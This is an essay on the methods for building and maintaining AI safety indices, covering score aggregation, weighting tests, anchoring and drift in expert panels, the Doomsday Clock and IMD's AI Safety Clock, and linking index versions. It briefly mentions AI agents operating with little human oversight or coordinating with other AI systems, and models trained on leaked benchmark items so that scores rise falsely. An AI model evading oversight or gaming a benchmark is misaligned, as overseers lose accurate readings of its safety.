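Suppose two safeguards fail independently, one 10% of the time and the other 1%. If an attacker must get through both, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. Cutting either failure rate tenfold lowers that to 0.01%, so strength in one safeguard offsets weakness in the other. If the safeguards guard separate routes to harm and the attacker can try both, at least one attempt succeeds 10.9% of the time. Cutting the stronger safeguard's failure rate tenfold lowers this only to 10.1%, while the same improvement in the weaker one lowers it to 2.0%.

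An index can reasonably let a strong safeguard make up for a weak one when both protect against the same harm, as refusals and account monitoring do for biological weapons. Such safeguards may share a weakness, in which case they make up for each other less than the combined score suggests. For separate severe harms, the index should set a minimum requirement for each.

Some critics of averages favour voting rules, which compare companies in pairs and count the indicators on which each is ahead. Freni-Sterrantino and colleagues explain that weights then do express importance, because the size of a company's lead on one indicator can't make up for a deficit on another. But a lead of 99 to 98 on a saturated test counts as a full win, so chance differences near the ceiling count as much as real ones.

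### One number or a table of separate readings

A dashboard shows each score separately instead of combining them. This leaves readers to decide what matters, and many will choose the interpretation that suits them. *Public services*, a research report by Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2006), acknowledges that composites are attractive mainly because they put a lot of information into a form that people easily understand.

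*Composite indices* (Heys, 2024) draws on four British cases, including the Health Index and a dashboard of national wellbeing, and concludes that a composite has value when its weights represent what society prefers or values. One case, a pair of measures that extend national income to natural and human capital, meets this standard by using exchange values to value things that gross domestic product leaves out (Heys and Taylor, 2024, *Inclusive Income Accounts*).

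AI safety has no comparable prices, but a publisher can still ask policymakers or members of the public about trade-offs, for example how large a fall in cyberattack risk would make up for a given rise in biological risk. This is better than asking people to divide 100 points among domains by importance, because the weights in an average determine how much of one risk offsets another. If most respondents reject any trade-off between two harms, the publisher has a good reason to report them separately.

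Another reason to use a table is that domains can move in opposite directions. In the 2015 Health Index, where 100 is the average for England, Westminster scored 109 for Healthy People and 82 for Healthy Places. Many London boroughs had a similar pattern, and a resident would learn little about either domain from an overall score near the middle. Paruolo and colleagues advise against combining components with important trade-offs. Freni-Sterrantino and colleagues are less consistent. They advise against both arithmetic and geometric means when domains are negatively correlated, but later suggest a geometric mean for this index.

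Missing data also distort a composite more than a dashboard, where the publisher can leave a cell empty. ONS's *Health in England* acknowledged that change in 21 of 56 indicators could not be measured for 2021, which affected the overall value. In the earlier version, when an indicator such as access to green space had data for only one year, the ONS used the same value for all four years. This makes the indicator look stable and pulls the total towards no change.

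The RSPH, a British public health charity, had warned the ONS that an index whose headline figure stayed roughly the same each year would tell people little, so few would use it. Publication later stopped, but the ONS said in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health and social care statistical outputs consultation*, updated in December 2025, that it planned to seek funding and aimed to resume. In the same consultation, 215 of 363 respondents favoured more dashboards and interactive tools, but this is weak evidence against composites because the question was about how to publish statistics.

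Dashboards also cost money to maintain. Research Live's *ONS outlines details of health, wellbeing and climate statistics cuts* reported in 2026 that the ONS would update its main wellbeing dashboard once a year instead of every quarter. This was a budget decision and doesn't settle which format is better, but a small AI publisher should choose a set of indicators it can afford to keep updating.

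Most AI indices have several kinds of reader, who need different things:

| Use | Most suitable form |
|---|---|
| Drawing public attention | One number, printed next to the weakest domain |
| Following the industry over several years | One number with fixed weights, plus the domain scores |
| Choosing a model for a particular job | Separate readings for the harms that the job involves |
| Deciding whether a company meets a safety standard | A minimum requirement for each severe harm |
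| Deciding what a company should improve | Separate readings, down to single indicators |

### Testing a ranking by varying the weights and methods

A publisher that combines its indicators should test how much the ranking depends on the choices it made. For an index of a few companies, this test, called sensitivity analysis, takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet or a short program.

Suppose company P scores 2.3 in all six domains, while company Q scores 3.0 in five and 0.5 in the sixth. With equal weights, Q leads on the arithmetic mean (2.58 to 2.30) and P leads on the geometric mean (2.30 to 2.23). If the weights are instead drawn at random, with every division among the six domains equally likely, Q leads in 81% of draws with the arithmetic mean, 55% with the geometric mean and none with the minimum rule. The order therefore depends mostly on whether the index lets Q's strengths offset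 its one weakness, and the publisher should tell readers this instead of announcing a winner.

Freni-Sterrantino and colleagues ran a larger test on the Health Index. They recalculated the ranking 10,000 times with different limits for winsorising, two methods of normalisation and several sets of weights. The areas at the top and bottom mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved a good deal. Weights caused most of the variation in the overall ranking, but normalisation mattered more within domains. All the runs used an arithmetic mean, so the test didn't vary the type of mean, which decides between P and Q, and it probably understates the uncertainty.

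For an AI index, the procedure could be:

1. List the weights, goalposts and averaging rules that a reasonable critic might defend, before looking at the results they give.
2. Draw combinations at random, recalculate every company's score and record the ranks.
3. Publish the range that contains the middle 90% of each company's ranks, and for each pair of companies the share of runs in which one beats the other.
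4. Hold one choice fixed at a time to see which of them causes most of the variation.
5. Leave out one indicator at a time and record how far the companies move.

The pairwise shares matter because two companies' ranges can overlap even if one beats the other in every run. The first step matters most, since a publisher can make any ranking look stable by testing only small changes. Completely random weights cover too wide a range, including divisions nobody would defend, such as 90% on a single domain. Weights that different experts have proposed are a better starting point.

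A ranking that stays the same through all this can still be wrong, because every run uses the same evidence. To account for errors in the tests, the publisher should run a separate simulation that also varies each score within its margin of error. In the first example, B stays ahead of A for any weight on refusals up to 93.75%, but that gives little reason to trust the ranking if the preparation scores of 60 and 30 came from two judges who disagreed about what counts as preparation.

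## Keeping an expert panel's standard steady from year to year

When experts supply the scores, an index can be wrong even if its tests, scale and weights are sound. Anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to last year's score, can keep a real change from showing in the index for years. Standard drift occurs when judges gradually require more or less for the same score, which can move the index when nothing has changed or hide a real change.

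A simple model of anchoring is partial adjustment:

r_t = r_{t−1} + a(x_t − r_{t−1})

Here r_t is this year's published score, x_t is the score the judges would give if they had never seen last year's, and a is the share of the gap between last year's published score and x_t that they close. Suppose a company's true score jumps from 50 to 80 and stays there, and the judges close 30% of the gap each year. They report 59, then 65, then 70, and after five years they are still five points short. Readers would think the company improved a little every year, although it improved only once.

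Anchoring also hides turning points. If a company improves by five points every year, its published score ends up about 12 points behind its true level. If the company then peaks at 80, with a published score of 68, and falls to 75 the next year, its published score still rises to 70.

To add drift to the model, split x_t into two parts:

x_t = q_t − d_t

Here q_t is the company's quality by the original standard and d_t is how much stricter than that standard the judges have become. If both rise by three points a year, the score never moves. Unlike an anchoring error, which shrinks once the company stops changing, a drift error lasts as long as the new standard does.

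A publisher can measure anchoring and changes in the standard separately by randomly dividing its judges into two groups. Both groups score this year's evidence, but only one sees last year's score. If the group that sees it gives 59 and the other gives 80, the difference is anchoring. The group that hasn't seen last year's score then also grades last year's evidence. If it gives 42 to evidence that earned 50 a year ago, the standard has tightened by eight points. With a small panel, the groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the publisher should average the results over several companies.

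### How strongly a starting number affects experts

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A 55-point difference in the starting number thus produced a 20-point difference in the median estimate, a ratio of 36%. Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring index, and in the partial adjustment model it equals 1 − a.

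Experience gives only limited protection against anchoring. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents either a high or a low asking price for a real house, then had them inspect and value it. The anchoring index was 41% for the agents and 48% for business students, and the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine suggested eight months on average, and those who rolled a three suggested five, an anchoring index of 50%.

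These results suggest that judges close half of the gap or somewhat more, so the 30% in the example above is somewhat pessimistic. With a = 0.5, the jump from 50 to 80 would appear as 65, 72.5 and 76 in successive years. But unlike the spin of a wheel in a question about Africa, last year's score contains a good deal of information about a company, and a sensible judge should use it.

How much weight it deserves depends on how fast things change and how noisy the new evidence is. If last year's score was accurate, the best share of the gap to close is

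a = V_change / (V_change + V_noise)

where V_change is the variance of real changes from year to year and V_noise is the variance of the error in this year's evidence. If companies typically move by five points a year and the evidence is typically off by ten, the best share is 25 / (25 + 100) = 20%. If companies typically move by 20 points, it is 80%. Caution that would be reasonable in a slow-moving field is therefore a serious mistake in a fast-moving one, and judges who formed their habits when AI companies changed slowly may not notice that the best share has risen.

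To show that experts are biased and not just cautious, a researcher has to show that their errors are predictable. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, did this with surveys from 1990 to 2006 in which professional forecasters predicted monthly economic figures. Suppose retail sales have been flat and the evidence points to growth of 0.5% this month. Forecasters who move only 60% of the way from the recent figures to what the evidence supports will predict 0.3%, and the real figure will on average be 0.2 points higher. Whenever they predict a change from recent values, the real change tends to be larger in the same direction. An unbiased forecaster's errors would not show this pattern.

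Campbell and Sharpe found significant anchoring of this kind across a broad range of economic figures. In the journal version of the study, they also found that bond yields didn't react to the part of the forecast error that anchoring explained, apparently because traders had learned to correct for it.

Readers of a safety index can't easily do the same, because economic forecasters find out within weeks how wrong they were, while nobody ever publishes a company's true safety score. The published scores alone can't show whether the judges are anchored, since several moves in the same direction could also come from a company that is improving steadily.

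### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock has the longest record of any symbolic measure of risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, put it on a cover in 1947. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set the hand at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good there.

For the Doomsday Clock's first 26 years, the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, alone decided when to move the hand. After he died in 1973, the magazine's Science and Security Board took over. The board meets twice a year to discuss world events, according to a Bulletin text that Sam Heydt (2022) reposted. It also consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

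The board that sets the Doomsday Clock appears to start from the previous setting. In *The Doomsday Clock*, a 2022 interview in The Walrus, Rachel Bronson, then chief executive of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that nobody calculates the time from data. She described it as a judgement of whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years.

That question invites anchoring. It also lets errors accumulate: if each setting is the previous one plus the panel's estimate of what has changed, every mistake carries forward until someone corrects it. Independent errors of about ten seconds a year would add up to about 50 seconds after 25 years (10 × √25), more than half the time now left on the clock.

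Still, the Doomsday Clock's panel doesn't seem to be anchored to its previous setting. ITWeb counts 27 moves up to January 2026, eight of them away from midnight. Between 1988 and 1991, as the Cold War ended, the Clock moved from six minutes to midnight to ten and then to 17, its safest reading ever. Until 2016, the average move away from midnight was 3.75 minutes, compared with 2.6 minutes for moves towards it. Unlike the US terror alert described earlier, the Clock did not move towards danger much more easily than away from it for most of its history.

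The Doomsday Clock's moves have been much smaller since 2017. That year's half-minute move was the first of less than a minute, according to Mental Floss' *11 times doomsday clock time has been adjusted*. In 2020 the Bulletin began stating the time in seconds, which Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) describes as a response to rapid global changes.

The steps had to shrink somewhat, since a hand at three minutes can't move forward by five. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing each step by the time remaining just before it.

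| Year | New setting | Step towards midnight | Share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 57% |
| 1968 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 42% |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 36% |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 29% |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 40% |
| 2017 | 2.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 17% |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 20% |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds | 17% |
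| 2023 | 90 seconds | 10 seconds | 10% |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 1 second | 1.1% |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | 4 seconds | 4.5% |

The steps have shrunk even by this measure. Every move towards midnight up to and including 2020 covered at least a sixth of the remaining time, but none of the three moves since has. If each of those three had covered a sixth, the clock would now show 58 seconds.

When the board moved the hand of the Doomsday Clock by one second in 2025, it argued that the world was already so close to the edge that even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* records. The board probably made such a small move to save the little room it has left, rather than because it thought the danger was growing more slowly. Saving room would produce small steps even if last year's number had no influence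 on its members. But it also changes what a second means. Two minutes in 2015 and one second in 2025 both stood for a grave warning, and the published method gives readers no way to tell which warning was graver.

The board's response to the war in Ukraine shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify anchoring. Bronson told The Walrus that the board did not move the hand after the February 2022 invasion because it had already accounted for the rising tensions. In January 2023 it moved the hand ten seconds forward, largely because of the war. The board may have underreacted at first and caught up later, or the war may have become more dangerous during the year. Only a record of each member's view in 2022, written before any discussion, could distinguish these explanations.

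The standard for setting the clock has probably changed too. The clock moved from 12 minutes to nine in 1974 in response to India's first nuclear test, which was also the first move after the board replaced Rabinowitch. He and the board never judged the same year, so nobody knows how much of the three-minute change came from the new judges. In 2007 the Bulletin formally added climate change to what had been a nuclear clock, and it later added other technologies. Covering more dangers should move the clock closer to midnight even if no single danger has grown.

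### Measurement or metaphor

Critics of the Doomsday Clock object more to its numbers than to the dangers it represents. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* criticizes the clock's "faux precision" and points out that the original setting of seven minutes to midnight left later boards plenty of room to move the hand back but little to move it forward. A commentator in The Globe Post agrees that the dangers are real but considers the clock an unhelpful way to understand them.

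The Bulletin replies that the clock is a metaphor. In an FAQ that Transcend reposted, it compares itself to a doctor who makes a diagnosis from test results and symptoms, and says it isn't predicting the future. In The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, a scientist who defends the clock argues that it is meant to alert people to dangers they don't normally think about, since governments won't act unless the public is concerned.

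This is a convincing defence of the clock as a warning. Few people would read a long report on nuclear strategy, and a clock face gets the subject into the news every January. But a metaphor doesn't support comparisons between decades, and the Bulletin makes them. In 2020 it said that the situation was more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War, and in 2026 it called 85 seconds to midnight the closest the clock has ever been to catastrophe. The clock showed seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A reader who takes these numbers literally would conclude that the world was far safer during that crisis than it is today, which may be wrong, and the clock can't show whether it is.

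The Bulletin could keep the clock and add a comparison that is easier to check. Each year, its board members could privately rank the present against a fixed list of past years, such as 1962, 1984 and 1991. If the present moved up the list, readers would know what the change meant without having to interpret a one-second move of the clock.

### The AI Safety Clock

IMD modelled its AI Safety Clock on the Doomsday Clock but gave itself more room, starting at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. It has moved the hand four times, always forward:

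| Date | Setting | Step | Months since the last setting | Minutes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 26 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | 24 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 | 1.0 |
| September 2025 | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 7 | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 | 0.3 |

The clock's September 2025 move was its biggest yet, as IMD announced, but it covered seven months, so the clock had slowed down. By March 2026 it was moving at a third of its original pace, although IMD called the pace of new model releases relentless in its announcement that month.

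Four moves are too few to prove anything, but this is the pattern we would expect if the team treats two to four minutes as a normal step and pays little attention to how much time has passed. The clock's speed would then depend on how often IMD updates it. Reporting each move in minutes per month, or updating at fixed intervals, would remove the problem.

IMD's page still showed 18 minutes in early September 2026. That could mean that risk had stopped rising or that the team had not done a new assessment. Readers can't tell which unless IMD also announces reviews that don't move the hand.

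When IMD moved the hand in March, it listed developments that could lead to the next move, which the Bulletin doesn't do. They included agents that work continuously across organisations with very little human oversight, and leading models that start to plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. Naming the triggers in advance limits drift, because later judges can look up what their predecessors thought was serious. It would limit drift more if IMD also said roughly how many minutes each trigger was worth. Michael Wade, who directs the project, says effective regulation could turn the clock back. The same kind of list would help there, since the team has never had to decide what a backward move requires.

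### Whether human rights monitors became stricter

Drift in scoring standards is difficult to prove, as two long disputes in political science show. Researchers who score governments on torture, killings and political imprisonment mostly work from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. For decades, average scores hardly improved.

In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that this flat line hid real progress. Monitors had gained more sources, looked in more places and counted more kinds of conduct as abuse. A government that treated its people the same in 2010 as in 1980 would therefore get a worse report in 2010.

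Fariss used a model related to the Rasch model from the first section. In simplified form, the probability that a country reaches at least level k on a scale is

P(score ≥ k) = σ(βθ − α_kt)

where θ is how well the government really respects human rights, β is how closely the score follows θ, and α_kt is how demanding level k is in year t. Earlier models kept the α values the same in every year. Fariss let them change for scores that came from the annual reports and kept them fixed for records of mass killings, which researchers revise when new evidence turns up. With this change, the model showed human rights improving over recent decades.

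David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the result in 2018. They replaced the data on torture, imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same improving trend, so the trend must have come from the records of mass killings. When they gave all the measures similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied in 2019 that his critics had looked for drift in how academics turn reports into scores, while his argument was about how monitors write the reports.

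The random-number test is less damaging than it sounds, but it shows what the model assumes. Once the α values can change freely every year, report-based scores can still rank countries within a year, but they can't show whether the world as a whole is improving. Adding the same amount to every country's θ and raising the α values to match would leave every probability unchanged, so the trend has to come from whatever the researcher holds fixed. If mass killings became rarer while torture stayed just as common, the model would still show a general improvement.

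If a publisher corrected an expert panel's AI grades by comparing them with a count of serious incidents, the corrected trend would mostly follow that count and miss any change in safety that doesn't affect it.

### Whether democracy declined or its judges became gloomier

The other dispute is about whether expert judges have become too pessimistic. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on matters such as press freedom and fair elections. Its scores, like those of several similar projects, show democracy declining around the world in recent years.

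Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) checked expert ratings of democracy against facts that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists are in prison. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the past decade, and suggested that constant news about threats to democracy might have made experts harsher. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out another explanation, that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways that such facts don't capture.

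Carl Henrik Knutsen, Kyle Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied the same year. They argued that countable facts cover only part of what democracy means, and that choosing which facts to count also requires judgement. A government may keep winning elections because it is popular or because it controls the television stations. They also looked for signs of growing pessimism in V-Dem's own data and reported little evidence of it.

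Little and Meng showed that the decline depends heavily on expert judgement. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the experts are wrong. Experts can notice what simple counts miss. A company with a published safety policy, a whistleblower hotline and an outside test before every release will get full marks for all three on a checklist. If the policy no longer commits the company to anything, only a judge who reads it will notice.

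When panel scores and counted facts diverge, a publisher should check which indicators account for the gap. The decline is probably real if grades fell mostly on indicators where judges can point to new, specific evidence. If grades fell by similar amounts on all indicators, including those with the same evidence as last year, the judges have probably become stricter.

### Scoring before seeing last year's number and before discussion

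The easiest way to reduce anchoring is to have judges score this year's evidence before they see last year's score. The publisher can then show them the old score and let them revise their own, with a written reason for each revision. Keeping both numbers shows how strongly last year's score influences the panel. Readers who want a smoother series can compute one themselves, but they can't undo smoothing that the judges did in their heads.

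Hiding the old score won't work completely, because judges may remember it, especially if it made headlines. Using new judges or removing the company's name from the file would help a little, though most experts will recognise a leading AI company from a description of its products. Hiding the score also makes the results noisier. If each judge's score has an independent error of 0.6 grade points, the average of seven judges has a standard error of 0.23, and the difference between two years has a standard error of 0.32. Panels that see the old score look more consistent than that, but only because the judges repeat their earlier scores.

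Blind scoring does not reduce drift. It may speed drift up, because judges who can't see last year's scores have less to remind them of the earlier standard.

The next remedy is to collect every judge's score in private before the panel talks. Otherwise, whoever speaks first anchors the others' scores, and junior members may hesitate to contradict senior ones. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, goes further by having experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. IMD notes that combining assessments works best when each assessor judges independently.

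Judges who score privately still aren't independent if they all read the same news and rely on the same evidence file. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula for repeated test runs, seven judges are equivalent to only 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent ones. Adding more judges with similar backgrounds would hardly help. A publisher gains more by adding judges who work in different fields or use different sources.

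Discussion is still useful after the private round, since one judge may know something the others don't, such as that a company has quietly dropped a policy. The publisher should keep the private scores so that it can see how much the discussion changed them and in which direction.

### Re-scoring reference cases

A panel can measure drift in its standard by rescoring the same fixed files, called reference cases, in each edition. Suppose a panel gave a reference case 2.3 last year and gives it 2.0 this year, while a real company's score falls from 2.5 to 2.3. The standard has tightened by 0.3, so the company would score 2.6 by last year's standard, a rise of 0.1.

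One case is too few to justify such a correction. If a judge's scores for the same file have a standard deviation of 0.3 across occasions, a panel of seven measures drift on one case with a standard error of 0.16, so a shift of 0.3 could just about be chance. With three cases, the standard error falls to 0.09.

The reference cases should cover the whole scale, because judges may become stricter with weak companies but not with strong ones. If a strong case's grade falls from 3.7 to 3.6 and a weak one's from 1.0 to 0.5, correcting every company's grade by the average drift of 0.3 would overcorrect the strong companies and undercorrect the weak ones. The weakest reference case should sit a little above an F, so that its grade can fall as well as rise.

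Gary King and colleagues (2004) used the same idea to compare survey answers between countries. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. Both groups also rated short descriptions of invented people, and these ratings showed that the Chinese respondents applied a much lower standard. After correcting for this difference, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

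This method assumes that judges apply the same standard to the reference case as to the real ones, and that they understand the case in the same way each time. Either assumption can fail for AI companies. After a scandal, a panel might judge a famous company more harshly but treat an invented one just as before. Judges who recognise a case may also repeat their old score from memory, which would lead the publisher to underestimate the drift. The publisher can reduce this risk by rotating through a larger set of cases and changing details that shouldn't affect the score.

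Files also go out of date. A judge in 2026 who reads a 2024 description of a "leading model" will picture a much more capable model than the one described. If the scale measures adequacy, the file must state exactly what the model can do. Otherwise, judges will assess the same precautions against a greater danger, and the publisher will mistake the change in scores for drift in the panel's standard.

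### Overlapping judges and models of their severity

Replacing a judge can change the panel's average even if nobody has changed their mind. If the newcomer grades 0.7 points lower than their predecessor, the average of a seven-member panel falls by 0.1. The publisher can avoid this by having the newcomer also grade last year's files, or by calculating the change only from judges who served in both years. Six of the seven judges on the latest AI Safety Index panel could have supplied such a comparison.

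Staggered terms make this possible every year. Replacing a whole panel at once breaks the link between old and new scores, as probably happened to the Doomsday Clock in 1973. But overlapping judges can't reveal drift that they all share. If all six who stay have become stricter, their scores will agree and still be too low by the old standard.

V-Dem goes further and estimates how strict each expert is. In its model, the probability that judge j gives a case grade k or lower is

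P(grade ≤ k) = Φ(γ_jk − β_j z)

where z is the true quality of the case and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. β_j measures how reliably the judge's grades follow true quality, and γ_jk is the judge's personal cut-off for grade k. A strict judge has high cut-offs. The model gives more weight to reliable judges and corrects for differences in strictness. To compare experts who know different countries, V-Dem has some of them rate several countries and asks experts to rate invented cases as well.

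A small AI index doesn't have enough data for the full version. Nine companies and seven judges give 63 grades in each domain. A scale from A+ to F with 13 grades has 12 cut-offs per judge, or 84 in all, before the model has estimated anything about the companies. A simpler version gives each judge a single number for severity:

score = quality − severity + error

This needs only 15 estimates for the same 63 grades, because the average severity can serve as the zero point.

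Even a simple correction for severity matters when judges skip some companies. Suppose a lenient judge gives companies A and B a 3.0 each, while a strict judge gives A a 2.0 and doesn't grade B. The plain averages are 2.5 for A and 3.0 for B, so B appears safer only because the strict judge didn't grade it. Correcting for severity puts both at 2.5. If every judge grades every company, severity affects all the averages equally and the ranking doesn't change.

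Severity models have the same limitation that Fariss encountered. If every judge becomes half a point stricter, the grades look the same as if every company had become half a point worse, and modelling cannot separate the two without reference cases or some other fixed comparison. A publisher with a small budget should therefore pay for reference cases before hiring a statistician.

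## Connecting a new version of an index to the old one

Reference cases show whether a panel has changed its standard. When a publisher changes the method itself, for example by replacing saturated questions or stretching the scale, every score can move at once, and readers need to know what an old score of 80 would be on the new version. The publisher has five options, listed here roughly from the weakest connection to the strongest:

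| Option | What the publisher does | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a break | Starts a new series and tells readers not to compare it with the old one | Nothing | Readers lose the trend |
| Splice | Joins the two series at one edition that it scored both ways | The gap between versions is the same in every other edition | Scoring one edition twice |
| Back-cast | Recomputes past editions with the new method | The old evidence survives and answers the new questions | Keeping an archive and rescoring it |
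| Link through common items or cases | Keeps some questions in both versions, or scores the same fixed cases on both | Those questions or cases mean the same as before | Old questions take up space and may leak |
| Run both versions side by side | Scores every company both ways for one or more editions | Later companies follow the same pattern | Nearly double the work, and two headline numbers |

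The order isn't strict. A back-cast from a complete archive is better than a link that rests on three questions.

Declaring a break in the series is the right choice if the new version measures something different, but if the publisher declares one every year, the index can never show a trend.

Splicing takes little work, but the result depends on the method. Suppose the industry average in the shared edition is 50 on the old version and 40 on the new one. To convert later averages to the old scale, the publisher can add 10 or multiply by 1.25. If the new average then rises to 48, adding gives 58 and multiplying gives 60, and the publisher can't tell from a single shared edition which is right.

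Splicing each company separately is worse. If company A scores 70 on the old version and 40 on the new one, while B scores 60 and 50, the publisher would add 30 points to A's later scores and 10 to B's. A would stay ahead in the joined series even though B scores higher on the new, presumably better version.

Rescoring earlier editions of an index by a new method requires the original evidence. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also asks pupils about their parents' education. When a pupil's answers conflicted, the analysts used the lower level of education in 2018 and the higher one in 2022. Because they still had the answers, they could recode the data from 2012, 2015 and 2018 by the new rule, as the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices* explains.

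The publisher of an AI index may have no 2024 data for a question that nobody asked that year. It can search old documents, but judges who know that a company later had a serious incident may read its 2024 safety policy more harshly than judges did at the time.

Publishers of AI indices have an advantage over school testers when they link two versions by scoring the same cases on both. Pupils tested in 2018 can't take a new test at the age they were then, but a stored open-weight model can be run on it unchanged. Without any overlap, the link depends more on assumptions. According to *Linking recent and older IEA studies on mathematics and science* (2023), some researchers have linked school surveys that didn't all share questions, which requires stronger assumptions about how ability is distributed.

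Scoring every company on both versions gives the most information because each company gets two scores from the same evidence. But if people do the scoring, a judge who has just given a company 70 on the old version will remember that score when using the new one. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes a design that addresses this by having half the participants start with one version and half with the other.

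### Calculating a linear link

Once enough companies have scores on both versions, the publisher can calculate a formula that converts one into the other. The simplest one matches the averages and the standard deviations:

old = μ_old + (σ_old / σ_new) × (new − μ_new)

Here μ is the average and σ the standard deviation of the companies' scores on each version. Suppose the companies average 60 on the old version with a standard deviation of 10, and 42 on the new version with a standard deviation of 14. Then

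old = 60 + (10 / 14) × (new − 42) = 0.714 × new + 30

A new score of 56 becomes 70. Both numbers are one standard deviation above their average.

It would be a mistake to use an ordinary regression line instead, because regression gives the best prediction of one score from the other by pulling predictions towards the average. If the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, regression turns the 56 into 68. A publisher that did this at every revision would shrink the spread of converted scores from 10 to 8 and then to 6.4, so the companies would seem to become more alike. Moses also points out that the regression line for predicting old scores from new ones is not the reverse of the line for predicting new scores from old ones.

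With few companies, the link itself is uncertain. If N companies have scores on both versions and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a converted score is about

SE = σ_old × √((1 − ρ)(2 + (1 + ρ)z²) / N)

where ρ is the correlation between the versions and z is how many standard deviations the company lies from the average. For nine companies and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 1.5 points for an average company, 2.1 for one that is one standard deviation away and 3.3 for one that is two away. The link is therefore weakest near the ends of the scale, where readers of a saturated index need it most.

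A link between versions may also fit some companies better than others. Testing experts reserve "equating" for versions built to the same plan, whose scores can replace each other for any purpose. Moses says that if the versions measure different things, the link depends on the group that supplied the data.

The SAT, a US college admissions test with verbal and mathematics parts, shows how large that dependence can be. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) gives median scores for students who graduated from high school in 1990. Matching these medians would pair a verbal 420 with a mathematics 500 for men, but a verbal 410 with a mathematics 450 for women. A safety index that adds a new domain could have the same problem, so its publisher should calculate the link with and without certain groups, such as companies that release open-weight models,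 and see whether the converted scores change.

### Why a link fails at the old ceiling

Suppose the old scale in the example ended at 80 and two companies had reached it. On the new version, which has more room at the top, they score 65 and 85. The formula converts these to 76 and 91 on the old scale. The first company seems to have lost four points and the second seems to have passed the old maximum by 11, although neither has changed.

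No other formula would solve this, because the two companies both scored 80 on the old version but score 65 and 85 on the new one, and the old version didn't measure the difference between them. The publisher can only report their old scores as "80 or more" and start their detailed history with the new version.

The ceiling also distorts the link for the other companies, because it makes the old scores understate how much the companies differed. If the old standard deviation would have been 13 without the ceiling, a gain of seven points on the new version should convert to 6.5 old points, but the formula above gives five.

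It is safer to fit the link between the old and new versions over the range where neither is near an end of its scale, as seismologists did with moment magnitude, and to state where that range ends.

### Link error

A publisher that connects two versions of an index through link items assumes that these questions are as hard as they used to be, but the difficulty of some will have changed. A news story may have made one harmful request easier to recognise, or a new attack may have made another harder to refuse. Link error is the uncertainty that such shifts add to a comparison between versions.

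With item response theory, an analyst can measure how far each link item has shifted relative to the others. If the shifts have a standard deviation of s across k items and are independent, the link error is

SE_link = s / √k

With 20 link items and a standard deviation of 0.20, the linking error is 0.20 / √20 ≈ 0.045. Testing a thousand models instead of ten doesn't reduce this error, because they all answer the same 20 questions. Only adding link items reduces it, and halving it takes 80 in total.

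On questions that a model passes about half the time, 0.045 corresponds to 1.1 percentage points. The link alone could therefore make a model's pass rate seem to rise or fall by about two points between editions.

*Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, a study of an international reading test, notes that link error affects only comparisons between editions, not rankings within one. Each edition of PIRLS and of TIMSS, its mathematics and science counterpart, was designed to share 60% of its questions with the next. The eighth-grade TIMSS mathematics tests of 2007 and 2011 had 126 questions in common.

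Errors also build up if a publisher links each edition only to the one before. Ten links with independent errors of 0.045 each give a total error of 0.14. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012) checked for this buildup in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* by giving a 2005 version of the SAT again alongside a 2010 version and calculating a new conversion for the old one. They found at most a moderate upward drift in the reading and mathematics scales.

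The link error formula accounts only for shifts in difficulty that differ between items. If developers train their models on the published link items and all 20 become easier by 0.3, the publisher will credit every new model with 0.3 of improvement that it may not have made. The calculated link error will still be zero, because identical shifts have a standard deviation of zero.

If the publisher has stored models from before the leak, it can run them on the new questions and place those questions on the old scale without relying on the leaked ones. This works only if the models pass some of the new questions and fail others. If they fail every one, the publisher can't tell from their answers how hard the questions are.

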